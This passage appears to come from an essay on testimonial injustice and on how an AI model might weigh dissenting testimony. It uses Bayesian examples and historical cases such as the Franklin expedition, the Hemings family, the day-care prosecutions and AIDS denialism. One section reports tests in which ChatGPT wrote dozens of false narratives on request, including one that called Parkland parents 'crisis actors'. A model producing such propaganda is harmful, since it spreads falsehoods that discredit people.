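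The size of the adjustment matters. In the earlier example, the report of eleven rashes had a likelihood ratio of 6 and raised the probability of solvent from 10% to 40%. If a model's training makes it treat the report as half as strong, with a likelihood ratio of 3, it reaches only 25%, and doubling the report's weight restores the correct 40%. But if the model never discounted the report, the same doubling raises the probability to 57% and gives the residents a credibility excess.

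Luzzi (2023), in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, argues that a hearer can commit testimonial injustice even when opposite prejudices cancel out and the speaker gets the right amount of credibility. This is a practical concern for AI because a developer might train a model to give marginalised speakers a general credibility bonus to offset a general discount. The average could be right while many individual judgements were wrong, because neither the bonus nor the discount depends on the evidence.

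Fricker thinks a single instance of credibility excess doesn't wrong the person who receives it. José Medina replied in 2011 that credibility is comparative. The jurors' excessive trust in the white witnesses is part of why they disbelieve Robinson. Fricker is right that credibility isn't generally scarce the way money is. But if two accounts contradict each other, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. An assistant that overrates the department's denial therefore underrates the residents' account, even if it has no prejudice against them.

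Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that giving someone too much credibility can also harm them. In one example, students ask an Asian-American student for help with an algebra problem because they have heard that Asian-Americans are good at mathematics. In another, a professor leading a seminar about black men asks the only black woman in the room what her experience would be. Davis objects that this treats her as interchangeable with everyone else in her group and welcomes her only as its representative. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it treated any user who mentioned being Inuit as an authority on Inuit history.

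### Inuit accounts of Franklin's lost expedition

In May 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with HMS *Erebus* and HMS *Terror* to find the Northwest Passage. He and 128 other men never returned. In 1854 John Rae, a surgeon and explorer with the Hudson's Bay Company, met Inuit who told him that about forty white men had been seen dragging a boat south some winters earlier. Other Inuit had later found around 35 bodies. The state of the bodies and the contents of the cooking pots showed that the men had eaten their dead. His informants sold him silver cutlery and a small plate engraved with Franklin's name.

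The British government accepted that the men were dead and later paid Rae a reward, but many people refused to believe the report of cannibalism. Charles Dickens attacked it in his magazine *Household Words* that December. He reasonably pointed out that Rae's informants had not seen the bodies themselves, that Rae had not visited the site, and that an interpreter had translated everything. But Dickens also wrote, "We believe every savage to be in his heart covetous, treacherous, and cruel", and suggested without evidence that the Inuit might have murdered the men.

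Later discoveries supported the Inuit accounts. In 1859 searchers found a note recording that the crews had abandoned their ships in April 1848 and planned to head south. In the 1990s archaeologists reported cut marks on 92 bones from the expedition, in a pattern consistent with removing flesh. In 2024 researchers used DNA to identify a jawbone with cut marks as belonging to James Fitzjames, captain of *Erebus*.

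Inuit had also told searchers that one of the ships ended up far to the south, in an area they called Utjulik. Parks Canada found *Erebus* in that area in September 2014. Two years later another team found *Terror* off King William Island, after an Inuk crew member, Sammy Kogvik, recalled seeing what looked like a mast sticking out of the ice.

The wrecks confirm the accounts of where a ship went, and the bones provide the evidence for cannibalism. Not every detail was accurate. Some Inuit had said that ice crushed one of the ships, but *Terror* is remarkably intact.

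### The Hemings family and Thomas Jefferson

Thomas Jefferson, the third US president, enslaved Sally Hemings at Monticello, his Virginia plantation. In 1873 her son Madison told an Ohio newspaper that Jefferson was the father of her children. He said she had become pregnant in Paris and agreed to return to Virginia only after Jefferson promised to free her children when they turned 21. Israel Jefferson, whom Jefferson had also enslaved, supported this account in the same newspaper.

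Most of Jefferson's biographers preferred the word of his white grandchildren, who blamed his nephews. But one grandchild blamed Peter Carr, and another blamed Peter's brother Samuel.

In *Thomas Jefferson and Sally Hemings* (1997), the law professor Annette Gordon-Reed found that historians had held the Hemings and Jefferson families to different standards. They had looked for reasons to dismiss Madison Hemings but had accepted the claims of Jefferson's grandchildren with little scrutiny, although the grandchildren contradicted each other and had a family reputation to protect.

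Gordon-Reed also compared Madison's account with the records. Jefferson was often away for months, but he was at Monticello about nine months before the birth of each of the known children Hemings had there. All of her children who survived to adulthood went free, and Jefferson freed no other whole family. Gordon-Reed argued that historians had dismissed the evidence unfairly, but she didn't claim to have proved that Jefferson was the children's father.

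In November 1998 Eugene Foster and colleagues published a DNA test in *Nature*. A Y chromosome passes from father to son almost unchanged, so men who share a male line have nearly the same one. Jefferson left no male-line descendants through his wife, so the researchers tested five descendants of his uncle. Their Y chromosome matched that of a descendant of Eston, Sally Hemings's youngest son. The Carr family's did not match, which ruled out the explanation most biographers had accepted, that a Carr was Eston's father.

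The test can't distinguish Thomas Jefferson from his brother Randolph, Randolph's sons or other men in the same male line. It also covers only Eston. The timing of the births helps address both limitations. Fraser Neiman calculated in 2000 that all the conceptions had only about a 1% chance of coinciding with Jefferson's stays if the father's presence was unrelated to Jefferson's. This is weaker evidence against a relative who visited only when Jefferson was at home.

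A committee of the foundation that owns Monticello concluded in 2000 that Jefferson was very probably Eston's father and most likely the father of all six of Hemings's children in Monticello's records. In 2001, most members of a rival commission disagreed and pointed to Randolph, whom historians had barely considered before the DNA test excluded the Carrs. DNA can't show how Jefferson treated Hemings, who had no legal right to refuse him.

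The same test counted against another family's account. Thomas Woodson's descendants had a tradition that he was the first child of Jefferson and Hemings, but the Y chromosome of his male-line descendants did not match the Jefferson family's. An assistant that accepted both traditions out of respect would almost certainly have been wrong about one of them.

### The day-care ritual abuse prosecutions

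In the 1980s and early 1990s, American prosecutors charged dozens of day-care workers with sexually abusing children, often in supposed satanic rituals. Many parents and therapists urged the public to believe the children.

In September 1983, police wrote to about 200 families connected to the McMartin preschool in California. They named a suspect and listed sexual acts for parents to ask their children about. Therapists then interviewed about 400 children. They repeated questions after a child had answered no, told children what others had said and praised those who described abuse. Some children later described secret tunnels and the killing of animals. The trials ended in 1990 without a conviction.

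Juries elsewhere did convict. In 1988 a New Jersey jury found Kelly Michaels, a nursery teacher, guilty on 115 counts, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years. She served five before an appeals court overturned the verdict, partly because of how investigators had questioned the children. In Texas, Fran and Dan Keller spent 21 years in prison. The only physical evidence against them came from a doctor who later said he had mistaken normal anatomy for an injury. In 2017 the district attorney declared them innocent.

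In *More Than Suggestion* (1998), Sena Garven and colleagues tested interviewing techniques from the McMartin case. A stranger visited children aged three to six and read them a story. A week later, interviewers asked the children about things he hadn't done. When the interviewers asked only leading questions, the children wrongly agreed 17% of the time. When they also used the McMartin techniques, such as praise and claims about what other children had said, the figure was 58%.

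Suppose that when something really happened, a child would confirm it 80% of the time (an invented number). If children falsely say yes 17% of the time after leading questions alone and 58% of the time after the McMartin techniques, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 80/17, or 4.7, in the first case but only 80/58, or 1.4, in the second. Interviewing more children adds little if the same interviewer pushes them all towards the same answer.

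Ross Cheit argues in *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014) that later writers overlooked credible evidence of abuse in several of these cases, so some defendants may have been guilty of abuse. But Kenneth Lanning, who studied the allegations for the FBI, reported in 1992 that he found no corroboration for organised satanic abuse, and Jean La Fontaine reached a similar conclusion in Britain in 1994.

An assistant can influence testimony the way those interviewers did. If it asks Noreen whether the rash began after the works changed solvents, she may start to remember it that way. It would do better to ask when the rash began and what else changed around then.

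### Four tests of testimony

| Test | Franklin | Hemings | Day-care cases | Noreen's road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Are the witnesses independent?** | Different Inuit groups told several searchers over decades | Two men supported each other in one newspaper | Hundreds of children spoke to the same few interviewers | Did households record the rashes before comparing notes? |
| **Are there specific details to check?** | Engraved silver, the location of a ship | Dates of births, the freeing of the children | Tunnels and dead animals, which investigators could not confirm | When did the works change solvents, and which wells taste odd? |
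| **How did someone gather the account?** | Through an interpreter | Through a sympathetic editor | Through repeated and suggestive questioning | Did anyone suggest the solvent before asking about symptoms? |
| **What did the doubters rely on?** | Some good reasons, and contempt for the Inuit | Largely the standing of Jefferson and his family | The interviews and the lack of physical evidence | One clean sample, or the reputation of the road? |

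No single test is decisive. The Hemings account does poorly on independence, because Madison could only have learned from others who his father was. It does much better on checkable detail, because a false story would have been unlikely to fit the dates of Jefferson's stays so well. Checkable detail is more useful than vivid detail, which the children's stories had in abundance.

The fourth test is easy to misuse. Because Dickens held the Inuit in contempt, his disbelief gave readers little reason to doubt their account, but his contempt was not evidence that the sailors had eaten each other. If historians would have rejected Madison's account whether or not it was true, their rejection was not evidence either way (it had a likelihood ratio of 1), and a reader in 1990 should have gone back to the records.

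The tests apply equally to powerful witnesses. Jefferson's grandchildren named different fathers, which should have worried biographers long before the DNA test.

### Who speaks for a community

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò argues that deferring to whoever represents a community can leave out the people with the most at stake, even if it seems fairer than applying these tests. The people who get to speak for a marginalised group in universities and newspapers are usually among its better-off members, and Táíwò, a philosophy professor from a Nigerian-American family, includes himself. He also argues that suffering doesn't reliably teach people what to do about its causes. In *Pressing Matters* (2025), Ramsoomair defends standpoint theory but similarly concedes that a marginal perspective can expose gaps in the dominant view without itself being true.

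Táíwò's alternative is to help people get what they need, and his example is Flint, Michigan. The city switched its water supply to the Flint River in 2014, and officials dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured, foul-smelling water. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the case to illustrate testimonial injustice. Táíwò emphasises that residents most needed to get the lead out of their water. They made progress by working with Virginia Tech scientists, who tested samples the residents had collected. An assistant could likewise help Noreen more by explaining how to take a valid water sample than by telling her it believes her.

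Deference also gives no guidance when members of a community disagree. Noreen says everybody on the road knows about the solvent, but she may not have asked the families whose wages come from the works, who may stay quiet at residents' meetings for the reasons Dotson describes. Many parents blame vaccines for their children's autism, but organisations of autistic and disabled people have rejected that claim.

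An assistant should report disagreements within a community as it would report a dispute among scientists, and shouldn't write "the community believes" if it has only one campaigner's statement. The disagreement may itself be informative. For example, residents may blame contaminated well water for a rash that affects eleven of thirty households. If the other nineteen have deeper wells, that supports the residents' explanation, but if they drink equally contaminated water, that counts against it.

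### Extending these ideas to generative AI

Kay and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, adapt Fricker's concepts to systems that produce text and images. They distinguish four kinds of injustice:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data | ChatGPT repeated the claim that grieving parents of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" |
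| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group | Users of the 4chan forum shared ways to make racist images with Microsoft's image generator |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the understanding to portray an experience accurately | The image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors of the past broad American smiles |
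| Hermeneutical access injustice | People get worse information because of who they are | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurdish |

These examples are from 2023 and involve much older models. The Parkland claim comes from a January test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, produced 80 of the 100 false narratives NewsGuard requested. When NewsGuard repeated the test in March with GPT-4, the model produced all 100. Both tests measured how readily a model would write propaganda on request, not how it weighs testimony. Kay and colleagues also note that amplification depends on a credibility excess, because people have to trust the model over the group it discredits.

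The fourth kind matters especially for dissenting communities whose languages are rare online, because a model can't fairly weigh accounts it has never encountered. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares the number of speakers and the online presence of 7,613 languages, and classifies 27% as "Invisible Giants", which are strong in daily life but nearly absent online. Javanese has over 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more presence than its size would suggest.

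Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, attributes the problem to "epistemic conformism", a tendency to treat information as relevant only because it is statistically dominant. A system with this tendency can obstruct both people looking for minority perspectives and people trying to contribute them. Frequency affects what language models recall, but models can also learn that one source is more reliable than another, so conformism is not inevitable.

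Mollema (2025) worries in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that models present Western concepts as neutral and gradually displace other ways of understanding the world. Ramsoomair worries that models hide the conflicts between views that help people notice what the usual view leaves out. An assistant could do this to Noreen by blending the two accounts into one soothing paragraph, when she needs to see exactly where they conflict.

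Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that automatically assigns credibility risks committing testimonial injustice. But an assistant can't answer Noreen without judging credibility, because ignoring her report is also a judgement. Kay and colleagues recommend asking affected groups to help design tests and evaluate the results. This is a good way to find harms developers have overlooked, although Táíwò's worry about who gets to represent the group applies here too. A group also shouldn't have the final say on whether its disputed claim is true.

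### Whether a model can commit the wrong Fricker describes

*Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems commit testimonial injustice. This is doubtful under Fricker's definition. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes a prejudicial stereotype as a disparaging association that resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment", meaning something like contempt for the group.

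A model can learn disparaging associations from text. It could also give the same report different weight depending on who made it, which *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tests with reporters described by race. The model might keep doing this even after being given evidence against the association, but there is no good evidence that models feel contempt.

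In this respect a model resembles Solomon, a character Fricker borrows from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small rural community where everyone thinks women are bad at abstract thought, and he has seen nothing to suggest otherwise. Fricker doesn't consider him morally at fault at that stage, but she does if he goes to university, studies alongside very able women and still keeps his belief. A model that ignored similar evidence would make the same error, though probably because of its training rather than ill will.

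On other accounts, a model could still wrong a speaker by discounting their testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Anderson's argument that innocent habits can produce structural testimonial injustice. For example, members of a privileged group who mostly talk to each other may come to share one view of the world and stop understanding anyone else's. Anderson's remedy is to integrate the groups, since individual virtue isn't enough. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to change its training data and who evaluates its answers.

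*Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) considers blaming hearers for the habits that led to their prejudice, and argues that a speaker can suffer testimonial injustice even when those habits don't make the hearer culpable. The developer of an AI assistant bears much of the responsibility for the assistant's habits. A company that didn't know its model discounted some speakers may have made an innocent mistake, but that would be hard to claim if it found out and released the model unchanged.

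Crawford, in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, argues that testimonial injustice is wrong because it fails a standard of interpersonal justifiability. Roughly, hearers should be able to justify to speakers how much credibility they give them. This standard is useful for an assistant's answers, whether or not a model can be morally at fault. A developer could justify to Noreen giving her report less weight because the households compared symptoms before writing them down, but not because of her accent.

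## Estimating the chance that the dissenters are right

After weighing the residents' reports and the department's denial fairly, an assistant still needs prior odds to combine them with. The one-in-ten figure for claims like Noreen's was invented, and a real one is hard to find. People often cite individual cases instead. Noreen may point out that doctors once doubted that bacteria cause ulcers, and that the Post Office defended Horizon for years. She would be right about both, but an assistant can't learn from either case how often people in her position are right.

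### Why stories of vindication mislead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 groups reject an official account over a century and 20 of them are right. Vindication makes a good story, so writers produce books and films about 15 of those 20, but about only 10 of the 980 groups that were wrong. Someone who knew only these 25 cases would think that dissenters are right 60% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. This is *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible.

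A model that learns from published text is exposed to the same bias. Horizon produced court judgments, a public inquiry and years of news coverage, while an unsuccessful complaint may have left only an unpublished letter. Some mistaken dissents are famous too, such as the belief in a flat Earth. The examples a model recalls most readily could therefore mislead it in either direction, so it shouldn't use them to estimate how often dissenters are right.

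Some dissenters were right but were never recognized as right. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. A community may lose its records, run out of money or die out before anyone checks its account. Counting only confirmed vindications therefore underestimates how often dissenters are right, by an unknown amount.

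The fact that other dissenters were right has almost no bearing on whether Noreen's wells are contaminated. The Post Office would have been wrong about Horizon whether or not there was solvent in her water, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The Horizon case rebuts the claim that official bodies never make such mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the county health department has made one.

### Two attempts to count both outcomes

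A better base rate would come from a list of similar claims that somebody drew up before knowing which were true. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012) came close to this in *Cancer clusters in the USA*. They asked every US state for its public reports on suspected cancer clusters (places where people thought there were too many cases) and added reports from federal agencies and journals. They found 428 investigations between 1990 and 2011, covering 567 types or categories of cancer.

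The investigators confirmed a raised rate for 72 of the 567, or 13%. They found some link with a suspected exposure in three investigations, but a clear cause in only one, which studied a cluster of cancers of the lung's lining around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at a naval shipyard, and shipyard workers often handled asbestos, which was already known to cause this cancer. The other two investigations, in Woburn, Massachusetts, and Toms River, New Jersey, found uncertain links between childhood leukaemia and pollution. In Woburn, the estimated odds of leukaemia were about eight times as high for children whose mothers might have drunk contaminated water in pregnancy, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 95.

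The base rate depends on the claim. People who reported more cancer than expected were right about one time in eight (13%), but fewer than one investigation in a hundred found any support for the claim that a particular exposure caused it. Chance also accounts for some of the 13%. If none of the 567 categories had a raised rate, ordinary significance tests would still flag between 14 and 28 of them. The number would be higher in practice, because people report a cluster after they have noticed the cases.

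Other features of the count make the second figure too low. About a third of the investigations came from Illinois, where hardly any of the reports named a suspected exposure, so there was rarely a causal claim to confirm. Some investigators had no exposure data or no authority to look for a cause. *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, a later review, adds that such investigations can't demonstrate causes, so a failure to find one is weak evidence that there is none. On the other hand, health agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries about clusters in a year and settle most of them by telephone, so the 428 that were investigated were probably among the more plausible. Several states publish no reports, and New York keeps most of its reports private.

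A second count comes from neurology, where doctors sometimes conclude that no disease explains a patient's paralysis, seizures or blindness, and diagnose conversion disorder. *Systematic review of misdiagnosis of conversion symptoms and "hysteria"* (Stone, Smyth and colleagues, 2005) combined 27 studies that followed 1,466 such patients for a median of five years. Of the patients diagnosed in the 1950s, 29% turned out to have a disease that explained their original symptoms. The rate was 17% for those diagnosed in the 1960s and 4% in each of the next three decades.

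The rate had already fallen before brain scanners were widely available, so scanners probably don't explain the improvement. Stone and colleagues think the earlier rate was higher because the early studies were worse. One early study counted gallbladder disease as a missed diagnosis without describing the symptoms that had brought the patient in. The later figure may be somewhat too low, since only six of the 27 studies reported that a doctor had examined the patients again.

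Stone and colleagues counted a patient as misdiagnosed only if the symptoms fitted a disease that medicine already recognised, so the 4% also leaves out patients with conditions that nobody had yet described. They would have been counted in the other 96%. The studies did not record which patients disputed their diagnosis, so the 4% is a base rate for doctors' mistakes and only a rough guide to how often dissenting patients are right.

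Nobody seems to have made a similar count for dissenting communities in general, and it is hard to see how anyone could without a register of claims that officials have rejected. The two counts support starting with a low estimate, though not a precise one, when a community blames a particular exposure for an illness. Noreen's case differs from a cancer cluster in ways that should help her. A rash can appear within days of an exposure, while a cancer may take decades, and a laboratory can test a well for solvent directly.

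### Helicobacter pylori

The ulcer bacterium story is probably medicine's favourite example of a vindicated dissenter. In the popular version, a lone doctor finds the cause of ulcers, the profession refuses to listen, and he drinks the bacteria to prove his point. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, writes that the medical elite "didn't want to hear otherwise". Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, claims that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics.

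The record is less dramatic. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed corkscrew-shaped bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a young doctor, joined him in 1981, and the next year they studied 100 patients and grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published their findings in 1983 and 1984, according to Good Morning America (2009), so they were hardly shut out of the journals.

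Many specialists doubted that bacteria caused ulcers, and an Australian society of gastroenterologists turned down Marshall's paper for its 1983 meeting. The doubters had some good reasons. Most people who carry the bacterium never get an ulcer, and finding bacteria beside an ulcer doesn't show which came first. An American pathologist had looked for such bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples in the 1950s and found none. Drugs that reduce stomach acid healed ulcers well, although the ulcers often came back.

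Marshall drank his culture of the bacterium in July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, as he had hoped. He did not develop an ulcer, contrary to the headlines. The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but it involved one person and did not settle whether the bacterium caused ulcers.

In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported a trial of that claim in 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year of healing, ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who no longer had it. In a trial in Vienna, published in 1993, ulcers returned in 8% of patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given a placebo. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried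 the bacterium. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The recommendation came 12 years after the first culture and six after the first persuasive trial. That was slow, and patients suffered in the meantime, but most of the delay was between a striking observation and the trials that could test it. An assistant answering a patient in 1984 should have called the theory promising but unproven. By 1989, five years before any official body recommended treating the bacterium, it should have told a patient whose ulcers kept returning to ask a doctor about it. It could have reached both answers by following the evidence, without a general rule about trusting outsiders. Warren and Marshall were also hospital doctors with a laboratory, so they weren't outsiders in the way Noreen is.

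### Two dissents over AIDS

AIDS led to two very different kinds of dissent. In the United States, people with AIDS and their supporters challenged how researchers tested drugs. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how they got researchers to take them seriously. In 1988 and 1990, more than 1,000 people demonstrated outside the agencies responsible for approving and testing drugs. The protests won attention, but the activists had to understand a trial's design to criticise it.

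Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't know. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his group, ACT UP. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but he later considered Harrington a "very sophisticated important contributor".

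One of the activists' complaints was about who could join a trial. Terry Sutton was losing his sight to an infection and wanted to try a new drug, but the researchers excluded him because he had already taken another one. They wanted the patients in a trial to be similar and to take no other medicines, so that any difference in outcome would be due to the drug. The activists replied that desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them, so the strict rules were spoiling the data they were meant to protect. Patients were well placed to know this. Their allies included Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor who had argued in 1983 that trials could either aim for tidy results or reflect the patients whom doctors actually treat.

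Activists became voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research. According to Joubert's summary of *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein also attributes to their involvement, among other changes, a wider definition of AIDS that covered conditions affecting women. But Epstein notes that the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. An assistant that took claims seriously only from users who had mastered the jargon would favour people like them. It would do better to supply the vocabulary itself, as Harrington's glossary did.

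The other dissent was the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS. Its best-known scientific supporter was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, said that AZT, an anti-HIV drug, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, which reduces mother-to-child transmission, although the manufacturer had offered it free.

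Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated the harm from undertreatment. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients who could feasibly have received treatment and the share who did.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated | Could have been treated | Gap | Lives lost |
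|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 2% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | under 3% | 10% | 7% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | under 3% | 20% | 17% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 27% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | under 10% | 40% | 30% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 27% | 86,400 |
| **Total** | | | | | **334,300** |

A life lost here means that someone died without treatment that would have extended their life by an average of 6.7 years. The lost years total 2.2 million. Using a similar method, Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government didn't offer nevirapine widely.

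The fourth column is the least certain, because nobody can observe what a different government would have achieved. If coverage had reached only 40% by 2005, the total would fall to 226,800, and at 70% it would rise to 503,300. Neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%, so the assumed 50% looks cautious, although both countries have far fewer people to treat. Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate by comparing South Africa with one of its own provinces, the Western Cape, which defied the national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* reports her finding that matching the province's record everywhere could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007. The Western Cape is richer than most of South Africa, so this comparison is also imperfect, but the toll was very probably in the hundreds of thousands.

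The two dissents were alike in their sincerity, courage, and hostility to drug companies and officials. But by 1999, researchers had thoroughly tested whether HIV causes AIDS. Combinations of drugs designed to attack the virus were keeping patients alive, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the virus were harmless. The American activists pressed for trials and changed their arguments as they learned. The one fact on Mbeki's side was that AZT has serious side effects, which the researchers who tested it had already reported.

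An assistant that always sided with dissenters would have had to decide which side in South Africa's AIDS dispute was dissenting. Mbeki disagreed with nearly all the world's AIDS researchers, but he led the country's government. The patients and doctors of the Treatment Action Campaign defied that government, and in 2002 they won a court order for wider access to nevirapine.

### Counting reports that share a source

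A low base rate doesn't mean that a community's claim must stay unlikely. Good testimony can raise it quickly, provided the assistant counts the testimony correctly. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that solvent from the works is causing rashes on Noreen's road. The figure is a guess, though it lies between the two rates for cancer clusters. The prior odds are 1 to 49. A household now reports a rash, and suppose that 30% of households would have one if the claim were true and 10% if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3:

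one report: 1/49 × 3 = 3/49, or about 6%

three independent reports: 1/49 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/49, or about 36%

Now suppose ten people post about a rash on the road, but all are repeating what one neighbour told them. Nine of the posts add no evidence because people would have repeated the neighbour's claim whether or not it was true, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at about 6%. If the assistant treated the posts as ten independent reports, it would multiply the odds by 3 ten times and become more than 99.9% sure.

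| Starting belief | One report | Three independent reports | Ten copies of one report | Ten copies mistaken for independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 12% | 1.5% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 6% | 36% | 6% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% | 25% | over 99.9% |

Mistaking copies for independent reports makes the estimate far less accurate here than choosing the wrong prior does. Before counting the ten posts, the assistant should look for signs of a common origin, such as the same unusual phrase or the same wrong date. It should also ask whether each writer saw the rash or only heard about it.

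Most real cases fall in between. The neighbours have talked to each other, but they have also looked at their own children's skin. Suppose each of the nine reports after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Together the ten reports then multiply the odds by about 15, and the probability rises to 24%.

The estimate also depends on how the assistant came to hear from these households. The figure of 36% is right if somebody picked three houses before knowing who had a rash, and all three did. But suppose the three families came forward because they had rashes, and the other 27 households on the road have none. Each household without a rash has a likelihood ratio of 70/90, or 0.78. Multiplying the odds by that ratio 27 times brings the probability down to about 0.06%. Three households in thirty is the 10% we would expect without any solvent. Hearing only from the affected families is survivorship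 bias again, so the assistant should ask Noreen how many households have no rash.

### When an unlikely claim still justifies action

At 6%, the residents' explanation is probably wrong. Whether Noreen should do anything about it is a separate question. If a precaution costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L*, and the chance of that loss is *p*, then the precaution is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. In other words:

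take the precaution when *p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose, using invented figures, that Noreen would pay $20,000 to spare her family the harm from contaminated water, that a filter for the whole house costs $3,000, and that a laboratory test of her well costs $200. Without a test, the filter is worthwhile only if the probability is above 15%, so at 6% she should not buy it. If a test found solvent, she would buy the filter, which would save her $17,000 compared with doing nothing. An accurate test is therefore worth paying for at any probability above 200/17,000, or about 1.2%. An assistant can tell Noreen both that the solvent is probably not the cause and that she should test the water this week.

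In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) describe a related argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. He argued that scientists need stronger evidence to accept that a drug is safe than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. He concluded that deciding what to accept involves value judgements. In 1956 Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could just report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Biddle and Leuschner side with Rudner, since scientists also make value-laden choices while producing the evidence. Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others is still a good habit for an assistant. If it exaggerated the risk to get Noreen to test her well, she would be relying on an inflated estimate when she considered the filter.

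The rule can go wrong in two ways. First, anybody can lower the threshold by describing a bigger disaster, so the size of the loss needs evidence just as the probability does. Second, a precaution may look harmless only because somebody has left out the main harm it does. Mbeki presented refusing AZT as protection from a toxic drug. Suppose that treatment adds 6.7 years to a patient's life if the scientists are right and takes away 2 years if Mbeki is right (the second number is invented). Withholding the drug is then the better choice only if the chance that Mbeki is right is above 6.7/8.7, or 77%. Parents who consider skipping a vaccine "just in case" face the same kind of calculation, because skipping it leaves their child at greater risk of the disease.

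### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

Mill's *On Liberty* makes the classic case against discouraging dissent, which a developer might want an assistant to do in cases like AIDS, where dissent led to so many deaths. Mill argues that the rejected opinion may be true, and that people who silence it assume they can't be mistaken. The opinion may also be mostly false but contain something that the accepted view has missed. Even when it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the truth come to hold the truth as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

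Biddle and Leuschner accept that dissent usually helps science but argue that some dissent harms it. Their main example is climate research. After Michael Mann and two colleagues published a graph showing the sharp rise in recent temperatures, two critics who were not climate scientists claimed to have refuted it. Biddle and Leuschner describe serious errors in the critics' work, which specialists quickly dismissed. In 2005 a US congressman, Joe Barton, nevertheless relied on press coverage of that work to demand Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann had to find lawyers and spend time replying. Biddle and Leuschner think that such campaigns also make other scientists afraid to study certain subjects or to state their findings plainly.

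They don't think that a bad motive is enough to make dissent harmful, because scientists who want money or fame often do good work. Instead they hold that dissent from a hypothesis impedes knowledge if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research protects producers from the risk of a mistake at the public's expense.
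4. The risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

Some industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles oestrogen, used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. That made them less likely to find any harm.

Noreen's neighbours don't meet these conditions. If they are mistaken, the error would mainly harm the works, so they are not protecting a producer at the public's expense. The conditions would fit the works better if a state agency found solvent in the wells and the company responded with a badly designed study.

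The account works less well for AIDS. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are unreliable. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their objections. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who doubt the safety of vaccines, go against the interests of the companies that make the drugs, so they fail the third condition even though their dissent is plainly harmful. The second condition is hard to apply because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. For example, one group of researchers may discard as noise data that another group considers meaningful.

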